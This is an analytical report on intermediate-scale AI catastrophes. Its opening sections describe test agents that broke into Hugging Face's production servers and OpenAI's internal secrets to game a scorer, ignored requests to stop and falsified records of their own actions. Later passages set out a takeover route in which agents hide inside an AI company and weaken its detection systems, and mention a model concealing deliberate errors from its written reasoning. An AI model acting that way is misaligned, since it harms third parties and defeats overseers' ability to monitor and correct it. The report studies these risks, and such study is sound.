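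The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI was using a version that did not make this check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. The tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the attack.

The agents behaved differently from one another. Some interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to stop. One hesitated because it recognised that the action it was considering was unauthorised, until another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and several ended their runs early as a result.

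#### How far the harm reached

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and that OpenAI said none of its customers' data was affected.

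As far as anyone has reported, the breach killed nobody and caused losses far below $1 billion, so it was not an intermediate-scale catastrophe. On Apollo Research's scale it would be a deviation, well below bounded loss of control. OpenAI was able to stop the test runs and lock away the research model. As far as the published accounts show, the agents had not copied themselves beyond the company's reach.

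Detection was slow compared with the speed of the agents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known unauthorised message for others |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 4 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal OpenAI service |
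| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags suspicious activity, and staff begin stopping test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came eight days after the break-in began and almost ten weeks after the first message. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know what another team had seen in May. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, largely by using its own AI.

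#### How the breach bears on the argument

The breach counts against the idea that capable misaligned systems will lie low. The agents could find and exploit unknown flaws in real systems, and they did so at once for a trivial gain that did not exist. They also misjudged their situation, as some of Kokotajlo's critics had predicted. Their aims ended with the test, so they had little to gain from waiting for a better chance to take control of the world. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, so the behaviour is not limited to one company.

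The breach is much weaker evidence about a system that does want to take over. These agents were cheating on a test, and the published accounts do not show them trying to seize lasting control. A patient system with larger aims would have avoided attention, so the incidents people discover will come disproportionately from impatient systems. We therefore could not estimate how many patient systems exist, even from a hundred more breaches like this one.

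The breach also does not prove that these models were in the intermediate range. Skill at breaking into a technology company's servers may carry over to hospitals or power grids, but the agents did not attack such targets, and physical damage often requires specialised knowledge of the equipment. With their access, they could presumably have deleted or corrupted a great deal of data. The worst disruption OpenAI describes in its own systems, the outage on 4 July, seems to have been a side effect of heavy activity. A group of agents that behaved the same way with access to a hospital network could unintentionally do much more harm.

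The agents' sacrifices complicate the wait-or-act calculation, which counts only each system's own chance of success. An agent that values what its peers learn may make an attempt that is certain to fail, if the failure would show them what to avoid. Acting early is then worth more to the agent than a 1% chance of success would suggest. Such attempts might also produce a series of small, visible failures, which would give people time to respond.

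Cotra nevertheless considers the breach far more serious than anything made public before it. Earlier cases of cheating typically involved one agent that altered a test or opened a forbidden file. She wrote that the breach felt "more than 50%" of the way from the cases of six months before to a full takeover. This figure is her impression of how far the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness had moved, not a probability or a measurement. The agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false entries, mostly small and fairly obvious experiments.

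She expected that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, leading agents would be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could draw newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed them more of its work, they could come to control how it built its next models. Governments and armies might depend on those models by then, which would make it possible to seize power by force.

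If Cotra is right, the intermediate range may be short, because the route to takeover runs through a few AI companies rather than starting with an open fight against the world. But the agents would have to keep their operation hidden for a long time, possibly through several generations of models. If staff uncovered it halfway, the agents would expect an immediate shutdown and have almost nothing to gain by waiting. Even a 1% chance of success could then be worth taking, and they would already have access to much of the company's computing power.

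## How strategic mistakes by advanced systems are judged

An AI system that tries to take control with a 1% chance of success, and kills thousands of people when it fails, may have made a mistake. But if it expected its developer to delete it the next day, the attempt may have been a good choice given its aims. People need to know which happened, because a system that misread the odds might do better with more information, a faulty one needs repair, and one with aims of its own will probably look for another chance.

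### Five explanations for one disaster

A strategic mistake is a choice that was a poor way to pursue the chooser's own aims, given what it could have known at the time. A disaster could instead result from bad luck after a sound decision, a reasonable gamble that failed, a malfunction, or a choice that served aims people did not share.

Suppose that an AI system commands a country's ships in a dispute over an island. A rival is sending a convoy there, and the system can either leave the problem to diplomats or blockade the island. It orders a blockade. A rival warship opens fire, and 2,000 sailors die in the battle. The government had told the system to value a successful blockade at 10 points, a battle at −50 and diplomacy at 2. If p is the chance of a battle, the blockade is worth

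10 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 10 − 60p

so it beats diplomacy only if p is below about 13%.

Investigators can start with what the system could have known. If its files included an intercepted order telling the rival's captains to fire on any ship in their way, a competent analyst who had read it would have put the chance of a battle at 30%, which makes the blockade worth −8. If no such order existed and the other evidence pointed to 10%, the blockade was worth 4, and the decision was sound even though a battle followed. The time available matters too, since an order that arrived ten seconds before the deadline may have come too late to use.

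They would also look at what the system predicted. If it recorded a 10% risk when the evidence supported 30%, it misjudged the odds. If it recorded 30% and ordered the blockade anyway, something other than misjudged odds explains the decision. Predictions also help distinguish bad luck from a failed gamble, though the difference is one of degree. A system that correctly estimated a 1% risk was unlucky, while one that correctly estimated 10% knowingly took a chance that was worth taking.

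If the operator saved the system's state, investigators can run the decision again, say 100 times. A system that orders the blockade in 97 runs probably has a settled judgement or aim. If it orders the blockade in only three, the original order was a rare lapse, more like a malfunction than a strategy. But some malfunctions repeat, as with the MCAS software on the 737 MAX, so investigators should also compare what the system decided with the orders that reached the ships.

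The remaining test is whom the choice served. Training might have taught the system to keep rival ships away from the island and to treat a battle as a loss of only 10 points. Even with a 30% risk, the blockade is then worth

70% × 10 − 30% × 10 = 4

which is more than diplomacy's 2 points. The government has suffered a disaster, but the system has made no strategic mistake. To check for this, investigators could rerun the decision after telling the system that diplomacy would win the whole island, although the convoy would land first. A system that shared the government's aims would switch to diplomacy. One that only wanted to keep ships away would not.

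| Explanation | Risk of battle on the evidence | Risk the system predicted | What else investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic mistake | 30% | 10% | The system had access to the intercepted order |
| Bad luck | 1% | 1% | The blockade was clearly the better choice |
| Reasonable gamble | 10% | 10% | The blockade was better, but by less |
| Malfunction | 30% | 30% | The system chose diplomacy, and a software fault sent the wrong order |
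| Aims people did not share | 30% | 30% | The system cared far less about a battle than the government did |

The choice alone does not show whether the system judged the risk poorly or had different aims. A system that valued sailors' lives properly could have chosen the blockade because it thought the risk of a battle was 10%, but so could one that knew the risk was 30% and cared little about a battle. A prediction recorded before the event can distinguish these explanations, if the system recorded it honestly.

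### Consistent and scattered errors

Rerunning a decision also shows how much of a system's error is bias, which stays the same from run to run, and how much is variance, which changes. For a numerical choice, the average squared error is the sum of two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the gap between a system's average answer and the right one. Suppose the right number of ships to send is 10, and investigators run three systems 100 times each.

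| System | Ships sent | Average | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 in every run | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 6 in 50 runs, 14 in 50 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 100% |
| C | 10 in 96 runs, 30 in 4 | 10.8 | 0.64 | 15.36 | 96% |

All three systems have the same average squared error, 16, but they would cause very different accidents. Investigators could reproduce System A's mistake on the first attempt. System C is right 96% of the time, but the other 4% of the time it sends three times as many ships as it should, which the rival might take for an invasion. Investigators who reran its decision ten times would have a 66% chance of seeing no mistake (0.96^10).

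Repetition can also prevent some errors. If a navy takes the most common answer from three runs, C's failure rate falls from 4% to about 0.5%, while A stays as wrong as before. This only works for plans, because a navy can't rerun a battle.

### How larger models and harder tasks change the split

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured bias and variance in language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tests covered science, general knowledge, AI safety and 500 programming tasks, with at least 30 attempts at each question or task. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

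The clearest finding is that models' errors became more scattered as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because models spend longer on harder questions. But the pattern also held within single questions, where a model's longer attempts were about as accurate as its shorter ones but varied more in their errors.

Model size had a mixed effect. The researchers ranked the difficulty of up to 5,700 general-knowledge questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were more consistent on the easy questions and somewhat more scattered on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same trend on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. The researchers also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to move step by step towards the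 lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their consistent error (bias) fell much faster than their scattered error (variance).

A model's bias and variance can both fall while variance makes up a larger share of its error. For example, if bias² falls from 8 to 2 and variance from 8 to 4, total error drops from 16 to 6, but the share due to variance rises from 50% to 67%.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such accidents could be intermediate-scale catastrophes. They add that if training rewards the wrong goal, bias could still become the main source of error as models improve.

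Critics think the inference goes too far. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, objects that the measure leaves out how much error there is. A model with very little variance and even less bias would rarely be wrong but would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments, and that the bias in the small trained models came from a lack of ability, so it isn't evidence of wrong aims.

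In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, members of the research team accepted that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications, and they revised it. They still maintain that the effect of longer reasoning is very robust and that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers another possible explanation for why longer reasoning increases the scatter in answers. It suggests that a long argument can plausibly support more of the available answers than a short one. The extra scatter would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

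The method also needs a known right answer, which rarely exists in a crisis, and it cannot detect a misaligned system that behaves well during tests. The researchers say such a system's errors would count as bias, but if it makes no errors in the test, they have nothing to measure. They also ran each attempt separately, whereas real agents may communicate, which can spread one agent's error to all of them. In the Hugging Face breach, hundreds of agents acted on the same false belief about the test's scorer.

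Scattered errors can have several causes, and *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes experiments to separate them. In the blockade case, investigators could show the system the intercepted order again just before the decision, to test whether it had read the order earlier and lost track of it. They could also prompt it to look for more information, to test whether it had never opened the file. The essay attributes any remaining failures to the system's values and predicts they will be rare. But it reports no results, and a failure that persisted after both changes could also come from bad reasoning about the odds.

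### Whether a very advanced system would blunder

One argument is that a sufficiently advanced system would not make a blunder that a human observer could foresee. It rests on Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines a system as efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error that you could systematically predict.

Such a system can still be wrong. It may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you can't know beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate. Similarly, if you think you have found a better strategy than the one you expect the system to use, then either the system won't use that one, or your strategy has a flaw, or the one you expected is better than it looks.

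The stock market is the closest real example of a system with efficient estimates. Share prices of large companies are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which will change by 10% in the next month. For plans, the Arbital article compares an efficient system to a chess program playing an amateur, who will never recognise one of its moves as a mistake. The article gives no example of an efficient planner outside very limited domains, and it excludes corporations because they can persist for years in errors that outsiders recognise.

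Even superhuman skill in a narrow field does not guarantee efficiency. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by slowly encircling its stones, a threat it failed to detect. Another program had discovered this weakness. The Go program could beat the world's best players in ordinary games, but it was not efficient relative to Pelrine because he could predict its error.

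A commenter on the Arbital page objects that an AI system becomes dangerous long before it is better than people at everything. Systems in the intermediate capability range are probably far from efficient, so the argument gives little reason to think they won't blunder. It can also mislead investigators, because someone who assumes that a system is efficient will interpret every apparent blunder as part of a clever plan, and almost nothing the system does could prove that person wrong.

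Efficiency would not prevent every disaster either. A system that lacks information has to take risks. If it takes 20 independent risks, each with a 95% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one fails, even if all 20 decisions were sound. A system that is efficient relative to humans may also face another AI system as capable as itself, and if they compete for something only one can have, at least one of them will lose.

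Rare events give any system little to learn from. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the yearly chance of use was constant over those roughly 80 years, the record is consistent with anything from almost zero to about 3.7% a year, at 95% confidence. A very capable system could learn more from indirect evidence, such as false alarms, but it cannot observe wars that never happened. If developers have given it the wrong aims, greater competence will only help it achieve them.

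### Why rational rivals can still fight

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained how two governments could each make the best available choice and still end up in a war that both would have preferred to avoid. He began with the puzzle of why wars happen, since war destroys lives and wealth and there should normally be some peaceful deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

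In his example, two countries must divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning everything. War is then worth

50% × $100 − $20 = $30

to each side. Any division that gives both more than $30 is better than war, so country A could receive anything between $30 and $70. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and the costs are fractions of the prize, A's share can lie anywhere between

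p − A's cost and p + B's cost

which here is 0.5 − 0.2 to 0.5 + 0.2. The result assumes that the sides do not enjoy gambling and can divide whatever they are arguing about.

The range can disappear if both sides are too optimistic. If each is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both sides that much. With these costs, a deal is impossible when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140%.

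Fully rational countries with the same information should agree on the odds, so Fearon asked why they might have different information and fail to share it. Suppose A has secret missiles that raise its chance of winning to 95%, so it will not accept less than $75. B doesn't know about the missiles, so it puts A's chance at 50% and will not give up more than $70. A could announce that it is strong, but a weak country would make the same announcement to get a better deal, and showing the missiles might help B defend against them. War can follow even though B's estimate was sensible given what it knew.

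Fearon's second explanation is that a country may be unable to make a believable promise. Suppose the countries will divide the $100 next year, when B's chance of winning will have risen from 50% to 90%. If A fights now, it can expect $30. If it waits, war will be worth −$10 to it, so B could leave it with almost nothing. B would promise A $40 to prevent a war today, but nobody can force B to keep that promise once it is stronger. Paying the $40 immediately would solve the problem, if B has something it can hand over. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power make such bargaining fail, and traced disputes over indivisible things to the same inability to commit.

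Fearon does not count misjudgements caused by the complexity of war as fully rational. Better AI advice could correct them, but it would not remove the incentive to bluff or make promises enforceable. It might make promises harder to trust if one government expected its rival to gain much stronger AI within a year. Similarly, a misaligned system may not believe its developer's promise to keep it running, and the developer may not believe the system's promise to behave.

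Fearon showed that rational leaders can choose war, but he did not show that most wars are rational. He set aside leaders who misjudge the harm a war would do, and leaders who gain from a war while their citizens suffer. So if two governments advised by AI went to war, the war alone would not show whether either system had made a mistake.

### How well models forecast and plan

The decision to blockade the island depended on a forecast of the rival's reaction. AI systems have become much better at forecasting in the past year or so. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not.

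In 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, where lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records at prediction, scored 0.081. Later that year, *AIA Forecaster* described a system whose performance on the benchmark was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. By July 2026, several systems had probably matched superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms.

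The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, though they do better in teams. Good Judgment offers superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the result, but the criticism is reasonable. Models may also copy the market prices they see, since GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) found that no entrant reliably beat the price it was given, although the superforecasters didn't either.

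Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, presumably because averaging cannot remove errors that many bots share.

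AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in a Metaculus tournament that ended in September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants may not have been the world's best and that the questions covered only about four months. A forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents, like people, are sometimes overconfident and miss connections.

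The best AI systems forecast short-term questions about as well as the best people. Strategy depends more on conditional forecasts, such as what a rival would do under a naval blockade and what it would do without one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts think they still trail superforecasters. Researchers are now studying conditional forecasting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

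Forecasters have also struggled to predict AI progress. In the summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, in 2026. AI has since solved one. A single miss could be bad luck, since one in 20 events given a 5% chance should happen. But forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, and outsiders can predict this bias, so AI forecasters do not seem to be efficient on this subject. Some experts reply that AI abilities rise together, so the many misses may count as only one.

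There is less evidence from strategy games against skilled people, and most of it comes from older, specialised programs. In 2022 Meta's Cicero joined an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. It finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. However, Diplomacy has fixed rules and possible moves, and nobody dies when an alliance is broken. The scenarios in Payne's nuclear crisis games had more realistic stakes, but the models played only against one another.

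### What outcomes and explanations can show

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. Suppose that half of all crisis decisions are sound and fail 10% of the time, while the other half are poor and fail 30% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the decision was poor is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%

A disaster is therefore evidence of a poor decision, but in one out of four disasters the decision was sound. After a success, there is still a 44% chance that the decision was poor. Investigators who examine only disasters would miss 70% of the poor decisions, including some that the same system might make again.

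A long record of predictions is a more reliable basis for judging a system. If a system put the risk of a battle at 10% in each of 50 separate crises, and battles followed in 15, its estimates were almost certainly too low. Real crises are too rare to supply such a record quickly, so most of it would have to come from simulations, in which opponents may not behave as they would in a real crisis.

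A model's own explanation of a mistake is easy to obtain but may be false. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to hide deliberate errors, the model's written reasoning seldom revealed them. Even a sincere explanation can leave out what drove the choice. People's explanations can be wrong in the same ways, and after the Minab strike some of those explaining the error also had reasons to shift the blame.

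Investigators can test a system's explanation by changing the facts it mentions. If the system's stated reason for ordering a blockade was that a convoy carried weapons, they can rerun the decision repeatedly with a convoy that carries food. If the system orders the blockade just as often, the weapons probably mattered little. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast US interest rates, and its explanation was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Its forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, which fits that explanation. Rerunning the test without the trackers would show whether the explanation was true.

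A model may also act differently if it detects that a rerun is a test, as models did in Chupilkin's study of willingness to start a war. Investigators would therefore need to reproduce the original inputs exactly. They can run such a test only if the operator saved those inputs and the developer kept that version of the model.

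## How likely intermediate catastrophes are compared with global ones

A government deciding what to prepare for needs to know how often disasters of each size will happen. AI has contributed to too few large disasters for anyone to calculate a rate, so researchers have surveyed experts, run forecasting tournaments and studied how often wars and terrorist attacks reach a given size. Estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to more than 20%, largely because they refer to very different amounts of harm.

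### What the Delphi panel expected

Saeri and colleagues questioned their 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. For each of 24 risks, experts spread 100 points over the five severity levels to show how likely they thought each level of harm was from 2025 to 2030. They rated only the risks they knew well, so 34 to 163 people rated each one. They answered once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards, and again assuming that they would adopt pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

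The table shows the average share of points that experts gave to "catastrophic" harm for four of the risks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |

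Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With safeguards, only five stayed above 10%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

With safeguards, the panel's estimates fell by the most percentage points for the risks it considered worst. A risk that starts at 21% can fall by more points than one that starts at 11%, so the larger drops may not mean that experts think those risks are the easiest to reduce. The estimates for dangerous capabilities, weapons and misalignment each fell by a little under half. Saeri and colleagues described the safeguards only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

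The paper shows the lower severity levels only as curves on a chart, but the average scores limit how many points "severe" harm (level 4) can have received. Weapons and cyberattacks averaged 3.49 on the scale from 1 to 5, with 21% of points on level 5. Level 4 must then have received between 7% of points, if all the rest went to level 3, and 55%, if they all went to level 1. For weapons and cyberattacks, the panel therefore gave harm of at least the "severe" level a chance somewhere between 28% and 76%. For dangerous capabilities, the limits for level 4 are 6% and 54%. Real answers were surely more spread out than either extreme, so the true shares probably lie well inside these limits.

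### Why these percentages are not frequencies

For most AI risks, the panel had no records of past events to check its percentages against, and Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of expert belief. The experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, especially for risks like misalignment that have little history. They also volunteered for the survey and rated their own specialities, so people who were already worried may be overrepresented.

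It is also unclear what some experts were estimating. According to MIT FutureTech, the survey asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a risk over five years. It did not say that the harm had to come from one event, and written comments show that some experts added up many small losses. One wrote that financial scams using AI already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". Comments on false information and cyberattacks also mention $20 billion, although the published threshold is $100 billion. These comments could all come from one person, but at least one expert seems to have used the wrong threshold. This report also counts only events as catastrophes, so a yearly total for fraud would not qualify.

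Deaths are only one way to reach the top level. An expert could have given points to "catastrophic" because she expected a $100 billion loss or the collapse of democracy, with few deaths. The panel did not separately estimate the chance of a million deaths, although Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* described its highest figures as a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm "that could kill millions".

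Nor can readers add the percentages across risks. Eighteen risks at 10% each would sum to 180%, which is impossible for a probability. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 = 85%

If all 18 always happened together, it would be 10%. The actual figure depends on how strongly the risks are linked, which the survey did not measure. Many clearly are linked. For example, competition between developers could lead to a badly tested model that someone then uses in a cyberattack.

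MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable". The comparison is a little unfair, because engineers assessing a dam, for example, have records of floods and of other dams. But the panel could be badly wrong and still have reason for concern. Even a 1% chance over five years of an event that kills a million people means an expected 2,000 deaths a year.

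### What forecasters expected

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and biology. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. One question was whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within a five-year period. Superforecasters put the chance at 0.01% by 2030 and about 2% by 2100, while AI specialists put it at 0.35% and about 12%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

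These numbers are far below the Delphi panel's 21%, but the tournament's threshold was 800 times the panel's threshold of a million deaths. An event that killed as many people as COVID-19 in its first two years would easily count as catastrophic for the panel but not for the tournament. The tournament also ended before the release of ChatGPT, and forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress since then.

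Fewer forecasts cover smaller disasters. Saeri and colleagues cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. They describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That standard is loose, since it would count estimates of 2% and 20% as consistent.

Righetti's model of biological attacks has a central estimate of a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic once AI can coach amateurs well, or about 5% over five years. This does not contradict the panel's 21%, which covers all weapons and cyberattacks. The model mainly describes global catastrophes, so it gives little idea of how common intermediate ones would be.

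### What a power law implies

The sizes of wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow a power law, in which small events are common and very large ones are rare but not vanishingly so. The number of events that kill more than x people is proportional to

x^(−a)

where a is a number that researchers estimate from past events. Each time x grows tenfold, the number of events falls by a factor of 10^a. There are four tenfold steps from 100 deaths to a million, so events above 100 deaths outnumber events above a million by 10^(4a).

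When *a* is low, a large share of events are enormous. The table shows the size of this effect, counting only events that kill at least 100 people and assuming that no event can kill more than eight billion.

| Value of a | Events above 100 deaths for each one above a million | Share of all deaths from events below a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | About 1% |
| 1 | 10,000 | About half |
| 1.4 | 400,000 | About 98% |

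When a is 0.5, about 99% of these disasters kill fewer than a million people, but these smaller disasters together account for only about 1% of deaths. When a is 1.4, they account for almost all deaths. So the next disaster will probably be an intermediate catastrophe whatever the value of a, but whether preventing intermediate catastrophes would save more lives than preventing global ones depends on a.

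Past disasters do not settle how likely intermediate catastrophes are compared with global ones, because different kinds of disaster have different exponents. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset found a value of about 0.5 for battle deaths in wars between states since 1823. At that value, wars that kill more than 10,000 soldiers would outnumber those that kill more than a million by only about 11 to one. For terrorist attacks, Clauset and two colleagues found a value of about 1.4, so attacks that kill more than 100 people should outnumber those that kill more than 1,000 by about 24 to one. Neither result covers the whole range from 100 deaths to a million. The war estimate applies only to wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, and the deadliest terrorist attack on record killed about 3,000 people.

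A power law can also help estimate how much the Delphi panel and the tournament disagree. Suppose the panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks referred only to events that kill more than a million people. If a is 0.5, the chance of an event that kills more than 800 million would be about 0.8%, roughly twice the AI specialists' estimate of 0.35%. If a is 1, the chance would be about 0.03%, between the specialists' estimate and the superforecasters'. Much of the apparent gap could therefore come from the different thresholds.

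The same reasoning makes the panel's figure hard to believe as a forecast of deaths. A 21% chance of an event above a million deaths implies about 24 events above 100 deaths in the same five years if a is 0.5, or one every two and a half months. If a is 1, it implies more than 2,000 such events. Nothing like this has happened since the survey. Either many experts were thinking of economic and political harm rather than deaths, or they expected most of the harm to come later in the period, or they did not think AI disasters would follow a power law.

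Suppose instead that AI contributes to one event above 100 deaths every year. An event above a million deaths would then happen about once a century if a is 0.5, and once in 10,000 years if a is 1. Even if people could count the smaller disasters perfectly, their estimates of how often global ones happen could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### Why AI might not follow the pattern

Records of wars describe what people did with the weapons of their time. AI could change both the number of disasters and the proportion that become very large, so an exponent measured before 2020 might be useless by 2030.

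Some kinds of AI disaster can kill only a limited number of people. A missile aimed at the wrong building kills the people in and around it, so repeated targeting errors usually produce many separate events, each with at most a few hundred deaths. A power law fitted to those death tolls would predict a rare targeting error that kills a million people, which is implausible unless the error starts a larger war.

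Other kinds of AI disaster may rarely be intermediate in size. If the narrow-range argument is right, a misaligned system either does little damage or takes over, so there would be many small failures, few intermediate ones and a substantial chance of a global catastrophe. An engineered disease might follow a similar pattern, because an outbreak that does not die out early can spread to much of the world. In both cases, a long record without intermediate catastrophes would be only weak evidence that a global one is unlikely.

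Copies of the same model could also make large disasters more common, because they can all make the same mistake at once. Accidents that would have happened separately at many hospitals or power stations could become one large event. Frequent small failures make large disasters less common if people respond to them, because operators can fix a weakness before it causes something worse.

AI harm will come from a mix of causes. Targeting errors and software failures may cause most of the intermediate catastrophes, while pandemics, nuclear war and AI takeover account for most of the global risk. Using a single exponent for all of them would obscure that a government could greatly reduce the number of disasters without making the largest ones any less likely.

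### Which would come first

If disasters of all sizes happened at constant rates, and those killing more than 100 people were 100 times as common as those killing more than a million, the first disaster to kill more than 100 people would have a 99% chance of killing fewer than a million. But if intermediate and global catastrophes each had a 5% chance of happening in a given year, the first catastrophe would be equally likely to be either kind.

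Catastrophe rates will change as AI improves. Weak systems can already contribute to a targeting disaster, whereas a takeover requires far more ability, so at least one intermediate catastrophe will probably come before a takeover. The Minab school strike was arguably one, but people still disagree about whether AI contributed to that mistake, so the strike has not clearly served as a warning about AI.

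A disaster will lead to strong limits on AI only if several conditions are met. It must happen while there is still time to act. It must be vivid and sudden enough to hold people's attention, and surprising enough to change the minds of people who had dismissed the danger. People must believe that AI caused it, and must want less AI development in response, not more. Someone must also have a workable policy ready.

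These requirements can make success unlikely even when each is fairly easy to meet. Suppose that there is an 80% chance of a large enough disaster in time, and then a 50% chance each that people blame AI, that they turn against its development and that a good policy is ready:

80% × 50% × 50% × 50% = 10%

#### Pandemics

A pandemic would be vivid, but people might never agree that AI had caused it. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19 and about where the 1918 influenza began. Even if they proved that someone had made a virus in a laboratory, its genes might not show whether its maker had used an AI model.

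The best evidence would probably be in an AI company's records, but a careful attacker could spread questions across several accounts and models, or download a model and run it privately. The company may also have deleted the conversations, and it would have an obvious reason not to search thoroughly for them. If a model failed to detect a dangerous request, it may also have failed to mark the conversation for storage.

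The public might also respond by demanding more AI. Researchers would use it to design vaccines and watch for new outbreaks, and its developers would point to the lives it saved. COVID-19 did not lead governments to take many of the available precautions against another pandemic, such as better ventilation in public buildings, and during an outbreak they would have little attention left for AI policy.

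#### Military uses

Armies have introduced AI gradually and keep much of its use secret, so there may be no single moment when the public notices a change. If a weapon kills the wrong people, critics may blame the officers, the government or the manufacturer. After Minab, all three were more visible than any AI model.

Military success is even less likely to turn people against AI. If a small number of AI-controlled drones destroyed a much larger force, rival governments would probably want such drones too. Robots that replace soldiers in combat are especially appealing because the army using them loses fewer people. Armed robots policing a crowd in a rich democracy might cause more alarm, but people could direct much of their anger at the police.

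#### Attacks on infrastructure

Investigators have a better chance of recognising AI's role in a cyberattack, because the AI may act faster than any human team could and the company hosting the model may have a full record of its use. In 2025 Anthropic discovered and disrupted a campaign in which hackers had used Claude to do most of the work. The company argued that AI developers should keep developing the same abilities because they were essential for defence.

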